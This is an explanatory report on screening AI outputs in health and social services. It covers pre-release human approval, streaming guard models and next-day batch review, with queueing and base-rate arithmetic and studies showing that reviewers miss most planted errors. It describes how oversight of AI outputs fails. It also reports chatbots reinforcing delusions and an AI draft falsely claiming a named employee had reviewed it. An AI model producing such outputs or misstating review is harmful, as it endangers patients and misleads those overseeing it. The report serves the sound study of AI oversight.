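# Real-time and batch screening of AI outputs in health and social services: safety, speed and usefulness

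## What do real-time and batch screening mean, and where are they used?

Hospitals, clinics, helplines and social-work departments use AI systems to write text for the people they serve, and sometimes about them. Some of that text contains mistakes. *Real-time screening* means any check that finishes before the person receives an output, or while the AI is still writing it. *Batch screening* means reviewing outputs in groups after the service has sent them. Both are particularly relevant to clinical-adjacent services, meaning those close enough to medical care or social support that an AI's output can affect someone's health or welfare. These services include patient messaging, prescription renewal, helplines and social-work notes.

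*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (2024) reproduces a draft that an AI system wrote to a patient with a sore elbow, whose knee had got better by itself. In the 103-word draft, the system raised a possible x-ray or physical therapy for the elbow and told the patient that no test results were available yet. The physician's own reply was 59 words long. Suppose the draft was wrong about the test results, because one had come in overnight and somebody needed to act on it within the week.

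If a nurse has to approve the reply first, the draft waits in an inbox until she reaches it. She reads the patient's message and the draft, opens the chart, finds the result and corrects the sentence. The patient waits a few hours and never sees the error. But she catches the error only if she opens the chart, and nothing in the draft prompts her to. The wording is fluent, and the real draft even ended with a line stating that a named employee had reviewed and edited it, before the physician had sent anything. People tend to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, which is known as automation bias, and a draft like this one makes this more likely.

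If software checks the reply as the AI writes it, the patient has an answer in seconds. The AI produces text a few word-fragments at a time, and a second program reads what has appeared so far and stops the reply if it classifies the text as unacceptable. This program is often a guard model, which is an AI model, usually smaller than the one writing the reply, that classifies text as acceptable or not. It might well cut off an instruction to take a dangerous dose, though the patient may already have read the first half of the sentence. It would probably miss the false statement about test results, because the words themselves are harmless. To catch that error, the software would have to compare the statement with the patient's chart.

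If a reviewer reads the reply the next day, the patient receives it immediately but unchecked. In the morning, the reviewer checks the reply against the patient's chart, finds the error and phones the patient. The delay does little harm because the result needed action within the week. If the patient had written about chest pain, the same careful review would have come most of a day too late.

The nurse's approval is a pre-release check, which means a person or software must approve the complete output before it is released. The software in the example performs a streaming check, which examines a reply piece by piece and can stop it midway. Both checks are real-time screening, while the next-day review is batch screening.

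### Timing, checker and coverage

The three designs differ in more than timing, which people often overlook when they discuss "human review" or "automatic monitoring". A service has to decide when the check happens, whether a person or software does it, and whether it covers every output or a sample. These choices are largely independent, so calling a check "real-time" or "batch" doesn't specify who does it or how many outputs it covers. Software can do a pre-release check too, by holding a finished reply for a second or two while it reads the whole text. A person can do a pre-release check on a sample, if a clinic holds back one reply in ten for a nurse or only those that mention a new symptom. Software can also do batch screening of every output, by running through the day's replies overnight.

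The timing of a check determines whether the service can stop an error or only repair it. The choice of checker affects which errors are found, since a nurse with the chart open and a program that reads only the reply will miss different things. Coverage determines whom the check protects. A perfect reviewer who reads a random one in fifty replies will find, on average, one in fifty errors. Over time, that is enough to estimate how often the AI goes wrong, but it does not help the patients who received the errors the reviewer didn't see.

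Services can also run checks in sequence. In a cascade, a lightweight check screens every output and passes only the doubtful ones to a more intensive check. The last step is often escalation, in which a person takes over the case from the AI and decides it.

### Where services use AI, and how fast an error does harm

How long a check can take depends on how soon an output could cause harm and whether that harm can be undone. If harm can follow within ten minutes, a review the next morning may improve the service for later users, but it cannot help the person who received the reply. The order below, from fastest to slowest, is a judgement based on how each kind of service works, not on measurements.

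In **mental-health chat and helplines**, someone in acute distress may act on a reply within minutes, and the worst outcome is permanent. The service may be unable to send a correction, because a helpline user can be anonymous and can leave at any moment. But leaving the person without a reply while a supervisor approves one may be worse than sending an imperfect reply. Observer reported in January 2026 that chatbots can reinforce delusions and harmful patterns of thought in people with mental illness, and so trigger psychosis or even suicide. This reinforcement could build up slowly over many replies that might each look acceptable alone, so a check that reads one reply at a time would miss it.

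Most questions in **health chat** are not urgent, but the provider does not know in advance which ones are. Saurabh Gombar, a clinical instructor at Stanford Health Care, gave Observer the example of pain in the left shoulder. In certain patients, a doctor might recognise it as an unusual sign of a heart attack, while a chatbot might only suggest an over-the-counter painkiller. The patient could be harmed within the hour, and a correction helps only if it reaches them before then. Gombar also described the opposite error, in which patients arrive convinced that they have a rare disorder because of one simple symptom. This can erode their trust when the doctor tries to rule out more common causes first. That damage is slower, and a good conversation can probably repair much of it.

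Some health chat now takes place inside the patient's own record. Epic, the electronic health record company, unveiled a chatbot called Ask Emmie in March 2026. It answers questions about symptoms as well as the chart, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review reported that Community Health Network, an Indianapolis health system, has launched Epic's Emmie assistant in its patient portal, where patients can ask what a test result means. Access to the chart should help with errors like the missed result in the opening example. It helps less in the shoulder example, where the missing information depends on a question that nobody asked the patient. Amazon One Medical's assistant has a form of real-time escalation for such cases, automatically connecting patients to clinical care if they display urgent symptoms,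 according to TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026). The same article reports that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the biggest health technology hazard of the year.

**Portal messages** allow more time for screening. A patient portal is a secure website or app where patients write to their care team to ask questions, request refills and follow up on laboratory results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that nearly 90% of US health systems have one. An error in a reply typically takes hours or days to matter, and a second message can often correct it if the patient has not yet acted. There is less time when a patient sends a message about something that needed an emergency call. Most organisations require a clinician to review the AI's draft before sending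 it, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*, though the volume of messages has risen by 153% since 2020. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies of these drafts from 2023 to 2025, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. Such tests involve no patient waiting for an answer and no clinician with a full inbox, so their results need to be read with some care.

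**Prescription renewal**, which Utah is piloting with AI, usually leaves a few days to catch a mistake. Because the patient already takes the drug, a mistaken renewal tends to cause harm by continuing doses that should have been changed or stopped. A phone call can cancel the order until the pharmacy hands over the medicine, but a dose can't be undone once the patient has swallowed it, and for some drugs a single wrong dose is serious. A mistaken refusal also does harm when the patient's supply runs out.

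**Clinical and social-work notes** are the slowest to cause harm, but their errors are in one respect the hardest to correct. A false sentence in an AI-drafted record of a visit may sit there for months before anyone relies on it. It is easy to correct on the first day, but once another doctor has copied it into a referral, or a social worker has included it in a report on a family, correcting the original no longer corrects the copies. The person concerned may never have seen the note and so cannot object. A service that ranked its risks by speed alone would check its notes last and least, even though errors in them can become hard to reverse. Some note-writing tools also produce outputs that can cause harm sooner. Epic's AI Charting drafts clinicians' notes and also recommends orders, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026), and a wrong drug order should be grouped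 with prescription errors.

### The scale of use

Health chat is also the setting with the largest number of users. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to ChatGPT. The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that OpenAI reached the January figure by analysing de-identified conversations. Both figures are OpenAI's counts of its own product's use, and "health-related" covers questions about exercise routines as well as chest pain.

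Independent surveys make heavy use plausible, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to find out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. These are the uses where false reassurance could delay care. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), based on a poll published in March, found that 32% of adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year.

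The work of screening depends more on the number of replies than on the number of users. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports billions of healthcare messages on ChatGPT each week. If a person needed one minute to check each reply, one billion replies a week would require more than 400,000 people working forty hours each. Many of them would have to work nights and weekends, because about seven in ten of the health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, according to Healthcare Dive's report on the same study. Any delay would also make the replies less useful to people who want quick answers. Speed was the most common reason for use in the Pew Research Center survey, and most of the users KFF polled wanted quick and immediate advice.

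User satisfaction is a poor substitute for checking outputs, because someone who has been falsely reassured may well consider the information helpful. Only 5% of people who use chatbots for health information told Pew Research Center that it was not too helpful or not at all helpful.

### Measuring a check

A hypothetical service sends 10,000 AI-written replies a day. One percent of them, or 100 a day, contain a clinically significant error, meaning a mistake or omission that could change someone's care or cause harm. A person needs one minute to check a reply and three minutes to write one by hand. These numbers are assumptions, kept round to make the arithmetic easier to follow. One minute is enough to read the patient's message and the reply, but probably not to search a long chart, and the person checking may still miss an error.

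A check's sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that it flags. Its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. If the invented service uses a check with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the check flags 80 of the 100 faulty replies and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 acceptable replies, which makes 495 false alarms. Only 80 of the 575 flags, or about one in seven, point to a real error.

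That last proportion surprises people, because 80% and 5% sound like a decent check. The explanation lies in the base rate, the share of all outputs that are faulty to begin with. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate, the share of flags that are correct is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The same check performs very differently as *b* changes:

| Base rate | Faulty replies a day | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
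|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |

When an AI makes fewer errors, a larger share of the flags its checkers review will be false alarms, unless the check also improves. A service can reduce false alarms by setting its software to flag less readily, but the software will then generally miss more real errors.

Sensitivity is also the harder number to measure. Staff who check the flagged replies learn how many flags were false, but the missed errors are in the unflagged replies. In the invented service, the 9,425 unflagged replies contain 20 errors, so a reviewer would have to read about 470 of them, on average, to find one.

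## Can people check every AI reply before it is sent?

A service can have a person check every portal message before it is sent if it pays for enough reviewers. In live chat or voice, checking every reply would make people wait so long that the conversation would break down. In either setting, reviewers will probably miss a good share of the errors, and hiring more reviewers does little to reduce that share.

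### Enough reviewers

The hypothetical service sends 10,000 replies a day. Checking them all at one minute each would take 167 hours a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts with no time for breaks or consulting colleagues. A seven-day week would require 147 shifts, or about 30 full-time people, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

A one-minute check is longer than the time doctors now spend on the average message. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that primary-care doctors typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, which works out to 36 seconds each. The comparison is rough because many of those messages presumably need no reply. Still, a clinic that asks the same doctors to spend a minute carefully checking each AI reply is adding to work they already finish after hours.

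The head count also understates the problem, because replies don't arrive in an even stream. They come in clumps, and a clump forms a queue. Suppose a single reviewer handles replies that arrive at random, and her checks vary in length around an average *S*. A new reply has to wait for everything ahead of it and then take its own turn. If *L* replies are ahead of it on average, counting the one she is reading, its average time in the system is *W* = *S* + *LS*. A general result called Little's law makes *L* equal to the arrival rate times *W*. The arrival rate times *S* is the share of her time that she is busy, written ρ, so *LS* equals ρ*W*. Substituting gives *W* = *S* + ρ*W*, or

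*W* = *S* / (1 − ρ).

For a one-minute check, the formula gives these times:

| Share of time busy | Replies checked per hour | Average time from draft to release |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 48 | 5 minutes |
| 90% | 54 | 10 minutes |
| 95% | 57 | 20 minutes |
| 99% | about 59 | 100 minutes |

Going from 54 to 57 replies an hour doubles the wait for a small gain in efficiency. If every check took exactly one minute, the queueing part of the wait would halve, but waits would still climb steeply as the reviewer approached full capacity. Removing the reviewer's idle minutes, as a manager might want to do, would make the queue longer.

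Replies wait much less when reviewers share one queue than when each reviewer has their own, because each reply goes to whoever is free first. The invented service receives about seven replies a minute if they are spread evenly over day and night. With seven reviewers on duty at all hours, which is the 21 shifts above, the standard formula for shared queues gives an average of about 19 minutes from draft to release. An eighth reviewer cuts that to about a minute and a half. Pooling therefore works only with spare capacity, which here requires three more shifts a day.

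It also works only while replies arrive at close to the average rate. If arrivals double for an hour in the evening, eight reviewers fall behind by about six replies a minute and end the hour with roughly 350 unread. Once arrivals return to normal, the reviewers need more than five hours to clear the backlog. A reply that arrives at the end of the busy hour waits about 45 minutes, and later ones wait less. A service must either staff for its evening peak and pay people to wait during the quiet hours, or accept these delays on busy evenings.

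Such delays are acceptable for portal messages, prescription renewals and case notes if somebody picks out the urgent ones first. In live chat, the delay repeats with every reply, so a conversation with 20 replies would involve half an hour of waiting even with the eight pooled reviewers, and more than three hours with a single reviewer who is busy 90% of the time. On a voice call, the one-minute check is too long even with no queue.

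One way to avoid the queue is to give each patient their own reviewer. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) did this in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, in which 100 patients at a Boston primary-care clinic talked by text with AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, before an urgent-care appointment. A physician, unseen by the patient, watched each chat through a shared screen. The physician had to interrupt if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, if the AI caused significant distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After the chat, the same physician stayed on the call to correct any errors.

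The seven supervising physicians stopped none of the 100 chats on these grounds, though the true rate of such stops could be as high as about 3%. Clinic staff had already judged that these patients did not need emergency care, and the researchers excluded mental-health complaints. Patients could read each reply as soon as the physician could, so the physicians were not checking replies before release. This arrangement makes sense for a first trial of a diagnostic chatbot, but as a way to run a service it takes about as much of a physician's time as holding the conversation in person.

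Mental health services would also struggle to check every reply. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that Grow Therapy's clients use between therapy sessions. It held 352,649 conversations in about ten months, or roughly 1,160 a day. Assuming a clinician needs five minutes to read each one, reading them all afterwards would take twelve full shifts a day. Approving each reply before it is sent would require clinicians on duty whenever a client might want to talk, and clients want such a coach mostly because their therapist is not available then.

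### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Even if a service has enough staff to review every AI reply, the review depends on the clinician noticing what is wrong or missing. In 2024, Chen and colleagues at Mass General Brigham made what is still the common argument for such review in *The Lancet Digital Health*. TechTarget reported their view that AI drafts can lighten clinicians' work, but only if a clinician reviews each reply before it is sent, partly because clinicians need to add instructions for the patient.

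In a simulation study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages each, with AI-drafted replies to review, edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained a significant error. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

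In a study of 20 doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients, at least 13 missed each of the four errors, and the average doctor missed two thirds of them, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. One doctor caught all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors, depending on the draft, sent the faulty reply unchanged.

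For each error, at least 65% of the doctors missed it and at most 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least 20% edited the draft but left the error in. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all drafts in live pilots needed a clinician's edits before sending. Services can easily count edits and may take them as evidence of careful review. But softening the tone or cutting a paragraph shows only that a doctor read the draft, not that she compared it with what the patient wrote.

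Doctors missed errors even when they had enough information to catch them. According to Medical Economics, the child's symptoms were textbook signs of ketoacidosis, yet 15 of the 20 doctors let the stomach-bug explanation stand. The doctors also didn't realize how badly the review was going. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

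If the reviewers in the invented service did equally well, they would catch 33 of the day's 100 faulty replies and approve the other 67. They would spend about five hours reading for every error they caught. This is only an illustration, because the experiment was small, with twenty doctors and four errors, and participants may have taken less care because no real patient was waiting, or more because researchers were watching. More than one in five drafts in the experiment contained an error, compared with one in a hundred replies in the invented service, so the service's reviewers would get much less practice at finding errors.

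A second reviewer would still leave many errors uncaught. If each reviewer misses two thirds of the errors, and they miss them independently, both will miss about 44%. The real share is probably higher, because a draft that sounds plausible to one doctor will often sound plausible to the next, and each may check less carefully knowing that someone else is also checking. A second reading would also double the number of shifts needed, from 21 to 42.

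### Why careful people approve bad drafts

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. A clinician makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice from the AI despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission when she fails to act because the AI didn't prompt her to. The doctors who passed on outdated vaccination advice made the first kind, and those who overlooked the signs of a blood clot made the second. Errors of omission are arguably harder to guard against because the draft contains no false sentence to notice.

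The clearest evidence of the size of this effect comes from images rather than text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI changes clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

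Checking a letter to a patient is a different task from checking a rating on a mammogram. Fluent, confident prose could plausibly make the bias worse, though the review found no study that tested this directly. Two other studies are closer to the task of reviewing text. The psychologists' paper cites a randomised study in which doctors who used a large language model, the kind of AI that writes these drafts, showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals whose accuracy fell below its starting level when they received incorrect AI advice.

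The same article reports that people defer more to the AI as its output becomes harder to verify. This is a problem for one-minute checks, because a reviewer can spot a misspelled drug name on the screen but has to search the chart to catch a false statement about test results. She therefore has the most reason to skip checking the statements that need that search. Explanations from the AI do not consistently reduce this bias and can occasionally increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

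*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated an AI used in the care of real patients at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. The AI advised clinicians inside the electronic record. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 encounters and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinicians' final documentation, so the clinicians filtered out fewer than half. In 62% of all encounters, clinicians did not change their notes after seeing the advice.

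In 118 encounters with that system, the clinician's initial notes contained a risk that the final version fully removed, compared with 67 encounters in which harmful advice got through. Patients may well have been better off overall, but the evaluation did not measure this. Human review still performed much as it did in the American simulation, with clinicians stopping some of the bad output but adopting most of it.

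By contrast, in the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers found little evidence that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. When they tried to classify notes by whether the doctor had the chatbot's help, the results were little better than chance. They also found no significant difference between the two groups in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

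This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the setting may explain the result. These doctors were consulting with patients, so they had a source of information other than the AI's text. A reviewer with a full inbox has only the draft, the message and whatever she takes the time to look up. The trial also compared notes in general and did not plant errors, so it doesn't show how many errors a doctor would have caught.

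Checking every reply also gets harder as the AI improves, because errors become rarer. Drawing on decades of research, Scult and colleagues report that even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching for a rare event for more than 30 minutes. In the invented service, a reviewer who reads without pause meets a faulty reply once every 100 minutes on average. All five authors work for, advise or collaborate with Grow Therapy, which would find it hard to operate if clinicians had to approve every reply. They also did not test how well clinicians perform when they read everything. But the older research does not depend on the company, and the doctors in the simulation were missing errors after only 18 drafts.

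Errors can be common. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) had seven oncologists examine 50 AI-written explanations of treatment recommendations for people with cancer. The oncologists found at least one critical error, meaning one that risked harm to the patient, in 5 of the 25 documents written from instructions alone and in 10 of the 25 written when the AI also had an expert-written example to imitate. The difference was not statistically significant, but both rates are far above the 1% in the invented service. A clinician who finds dangerous errors this often has good reason to stay alert.

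Those oncologists were looking for errors and marking them by type and severity, which is a different task from working through an inbox of messages. The researchers had also fixed the wording of the standard parts of each document in advance, so clinicians only needed to check the parts the AI had written freely. Other services could do the same to shorten the reading without asking anyone to read faster.

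### The Therabot trial

The best-known example of staff reading every reply from an AI is the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, and supporters of human oversight often cite it for that reason. The trial, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them the chatbot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Symptoms fell further in the Therabot group.

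Accounts differ on when people read Therabot's messages. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a syndicated New York Times article, reported that a human reviewed all of them before users received them. If so, people checked thousands of live chat replies before release, which would be a strong counterexample to the queueing argument above.

The better evidence suggests that staff read Therabot's replies after they were sent. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an academic's summary of the trial paper, describes trained staff supervising the replies "post-transmission" and contacting the participant if one was inappropriate. Nicholas Jacobson, the paper's senior author, said in Depresh Mode's *Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson* (2025) that the team monitored every message to and from Therabot "in near real-time",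 which is consistent with reading replies soon after they were sent. The corrections also suggest this, because staff would not need to contact a participant about a reply they had held back.

Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. A brief from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, where Jacobson works, gives the same counts and adds that participants who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. At a minute per reply, a reviewer would read for more than 30 hours, on average, between corrections.

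These figures count only the bad replies that staff acted on, so we can't tell how many they missed. The trial also excluded people with suicidal ideation, mania or psychosis (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*), who are among those most likely to need help quickly. An open service would have a much weaker filter or none. Because staff supervised everyone who had the chatbot, the trial can't show how much the supervision contributed to the result.

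The Therabot trial does show how much effort checking takes. Jacobson said that he read nearly every message himself in the first half of the trial and didn't get much sleep. Participants often wrote in the middle of the night. Each used Therabot for about six hours, and holding each of a participant's 260 messages for a one-minute check would have added more than four hours of waiting. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes the first author, Michael Heinz, as saying that a study team must be equipped to intervene, "possibly right away". Reading messages soon after they were sent allowed this without slowing the conversation, but the 13 inappropriate replies reached participants before anyone had checked them.

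Jacobson plans to reduce human oversight in later versions of Therabot as evidence of safety builds up, with software flagging the messages that a person should read. Olisaeloka and colleagues, who reviewed 21 mental-health chatbots, judged manual review of every interaction unlikely to scale. Most of the studies they reviewed reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot.

### What approval is still good for

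The detection results are poor enough to raise the question of why a service should keep human approval, apart from any legal duty. Defenders of human approval make three main arguments, some stronger than others.

The first is accountability. When a named nurse approves a message, the patient knows whom to ask about it, and the clinic knows who can explain the decision. Software can't take responsibility in that sense, and the poor detection rates don't weaken this argument. But approval establishes who answers for an error and does little to prevent it. If a clinic gives the nurse one minute per reply and a constant backlog, it makes her answerable for mistakes she had little chance of finding. Whoever set the pace is then at least partly responsible.

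Context is, in principle, the stronger argument for human review. A clinician may know things that aren't in any record, such as that the patient always plays down pain or that the daughter writes her mother's messages. She can also open the chart, as the nurse in the opening example had to. But the evidence suggests that reviewers often don't use the context they have. The doctors who accepted the stomach bug diagnosis had the child's symptoms in front of them. For reviewers to use context, a service has to allow time to read the chart, which uses up some of the time the draft saved. It probably also has to make the reviewer form a view of the patient's message before she sees the AI's answer.

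Patients' trust is the weakest of the three. Patients may well feel safer with a message that a clinician has approved, and Scult and colleagues have the impression that clients see the benefit of a supervised tool over a general chatbot. But a patient who reads "reviewed by your care team" will reasonably assume that somebody checked the facts. If the reviewer misses two out of three errors, the label makes the patient less likely to question a reply that contains one.

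A service can test how well its own reviewers catch errors. It can put drafts with known errors into the queue, as Biro and colleagues did, count how many the reviewers approve, and withdraw them before they reach a patient. The test takes each reviewer a few minutes a week. Without it, a manager who sees that staff approved 98% of the drafts cannot tell whether the drafts were right or the staff had stopped checking them.

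## How much of the time saved by AI does checking use up?

In hospitals that timed replies to patients, checking and editing used up all or nearly all the time that AI drafting saved. AI-written notes save more time after checking, though less consistently in studies with no financial ties to the product. Both sets of timings cover only staff time, so they leave out what patients lose by waiting.

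### The break-even point

A draft saves the time a person would have spent writing, minus the time she spends checking the draft and, for some drafts, editing it:

*time saved per output* = *W* − (*C* + *pE*)

Here *W* is the time to write the output by hand, *C* the time to check a draft, *p* the share of drafts that need editing and *E* the time an edit takes. Both *W* and *C* include reading the patient's message. In the invented service, writing takes three minutes and checking takes one. If 40% of drafts need two minutes of editing, the average saving is 3 − (1 + 0.8) = 1.2 minutes per reply. At 10,000 replies a day, staff work 300 hours instead of 500. Checking and editing use up 60% of the time the service would save by sending every draft without checking it.

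The saving disappears if a careful check takes 2.2 minutes, which is a short time in which to read a message and a reply and find a test result in the chart. It also disappears if every draft needs both the one-minute check and the two-minute edit.

The formula assumes that staff use every draft. A clinician who reads a draft and then writes her own reply saves no time and loses the time she spent reading. If staff use a share *u* of the drafts and lose time *r* on each one they discard, the average saving becomes *u*(*W* − *C* − *pE*) − (1 − *u*)*r*. If staff use 20% of the drafts, the invented service loses time overall when they lose more than 18 seconds on each discarded draft.

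### Timings of message drafts

Twenty percent is a realistic figure for the share of AI-drafted responses that get used. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* found that average use was no higher than that in the live pilots that reported it. In one pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

Early studies did not show that AI drafts saved time. The same review includes a 2023 pilot at Stanford with 162 clinicians, which found no change in the time they spent reading messages or writing replies. At the University of California San Diego, researchers gave 52 volunteer physicians access to drafts, with a random half starting three weeks after the others, and compared both groups with 70 colleagues who had no drafts. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reports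 that reading time rose by about 22% and reply time fell by about 6%, though the fall could have been chance. Before the drafts arrived, these physicians typically read for about 26 seconds and wrote for about 70, so the changes amount to nearly six more seconds of reading and about four fewer of writing. The researchers had chosen the number of participants to detect a 20% cut in the time spent answering messages.

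A later study at a Dutch university hospital comes closest to measuring the formula's terms. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) used the hospital's computer logs to time 919 replies that 100 clinicians sent in spring 2024. For each message, the clinician could start from the AI's draft or from a blank page.

| How the clinician replied | Seconds before starting the reply | Seconds writing | Total seconds |
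|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| From the draft, keeping less than 10% of it | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| From the draft, keeping 10% or more | 53 | 74 | 153 |

These are medians, so the columns don't add up exactly. When clinicians could use the draft, they spent 19 more seconds reading and 14 fewer seconds writing. The four-second difference in total time was not statistically significant. Only about a quarter of all replies kept a meaningful part of the draft. When clinicians started from a draft and then deleted most of it, the typical reply took 14 seconds longer than one written from scratch.

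The comparison is weaker because clinicians chose when to use a draft. They probably used drafts for the messages that suited them, which should have made drafts look faster than they were. But replies that kept part of the draft were longer, at 54 words compared with 34, so patients received more text for the same amount of work. The researchers did not ask patients whether they preferred the longer replies.

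The typical draft was about 50 words long, and 19 seconds is roughly enough to read it once. Some clinicians may have opened the chart later, while editing, but the timings leave little time for a thorough check. The doctors in the simulation described earlier missed most of the planted errors. If a quick check already uses up the time saved, a check careful enough to catch those errors would probably make using AI drafts slower than writing by hand.

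Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, did find a small gain when they analysed the inbox logs of 75 health professionals in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024. Drafts shortened message turnaround by 6.76%, although staff needed slightly more steps in the inbox. That would save about 11 seconds on a reply that takes 157 seconds. This study was also observational, and staff used only 19.4% of the drafts.

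The New York system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that staff never answered. Many of those messages presumably needed no answer, but staff still had to look past the drafts. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that the researchers suggest future systems draft only where a draft is likely to help. This would raise *u* in the formula with discarded drafts, and it may be the easiest improvement available.

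### Whether better drafts would help

The live pilots in the systematic review and the Dutch study all used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Newer models write better, so their drafts should need less editing. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much less in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* They had AI models draft replies to patient messages that clinicians had already answered. A separate model then matched each draft to the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and counted what the clinician would have had to add and delete.

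The best commercial model in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have cut editing by an estimated 26%. Its drafts covered 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies, so a clinician who kept only what she would have written herself would have deleted about four fifths of the draft.

The researchers then tried using one clinician's reply as the draft for another, which would have cut editing by only 24%. By this measure, the AI was already about as close to a given clinician as a colleague would be. Much of the remaining gap must come from differences between clinicians, which a generally better model can't remove. But the method probably also overstates the editing needed, because few doctors would rewrite three quarters of a colleague's sensible reply just because they would have written it differently.

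Part of the gap is substantive. Clinicians asked the patient about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the smaller models used without adaptation did so in 2%. Those models gave a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. If the right response to "my back hurts" is to ask where it hurts, the clinician has to discard a paragraph on likely causes and start again.

Dartmouth's article on this research, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), reports that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. The Dutch timings for mostly deleted drafts make that plausible for some messages. But Seegmiller and colleagues estimated editing by comparing texts and did not use the models on live messages, so they did not measure how long editing takes.

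Even a draft that needs almost no editing needs checking. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases and changed only about 8% of the content, but they reported no significant time saving because they remained responsible for the reports and had to verify everything. The study was small and measured perceived time, but its result fits the formula, since better writing lowers *pE* without changing *C*. In the invented service, flawless drafts with a careful check of 2.2 minutes would save 0.8 minutes per reply, which assumes that staff keep checking drafts that are never wrong.

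To lower *C* without lowering the standard of the check, a service has to make facts quicker to verify, for example by showing the test result beside the sentence that depends on it. The reviewer would still have to notice anything the draft left out.

### AI-written notes in clinics

AI could save clinicians more time on notes than on messages, because notes are longer and clinicians have to write one after every visit. Clinicians can also check much of a drafted note from memory, because they were present at the conversation. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 studies of AI-assisted documentation, many of them about "AI scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the note.

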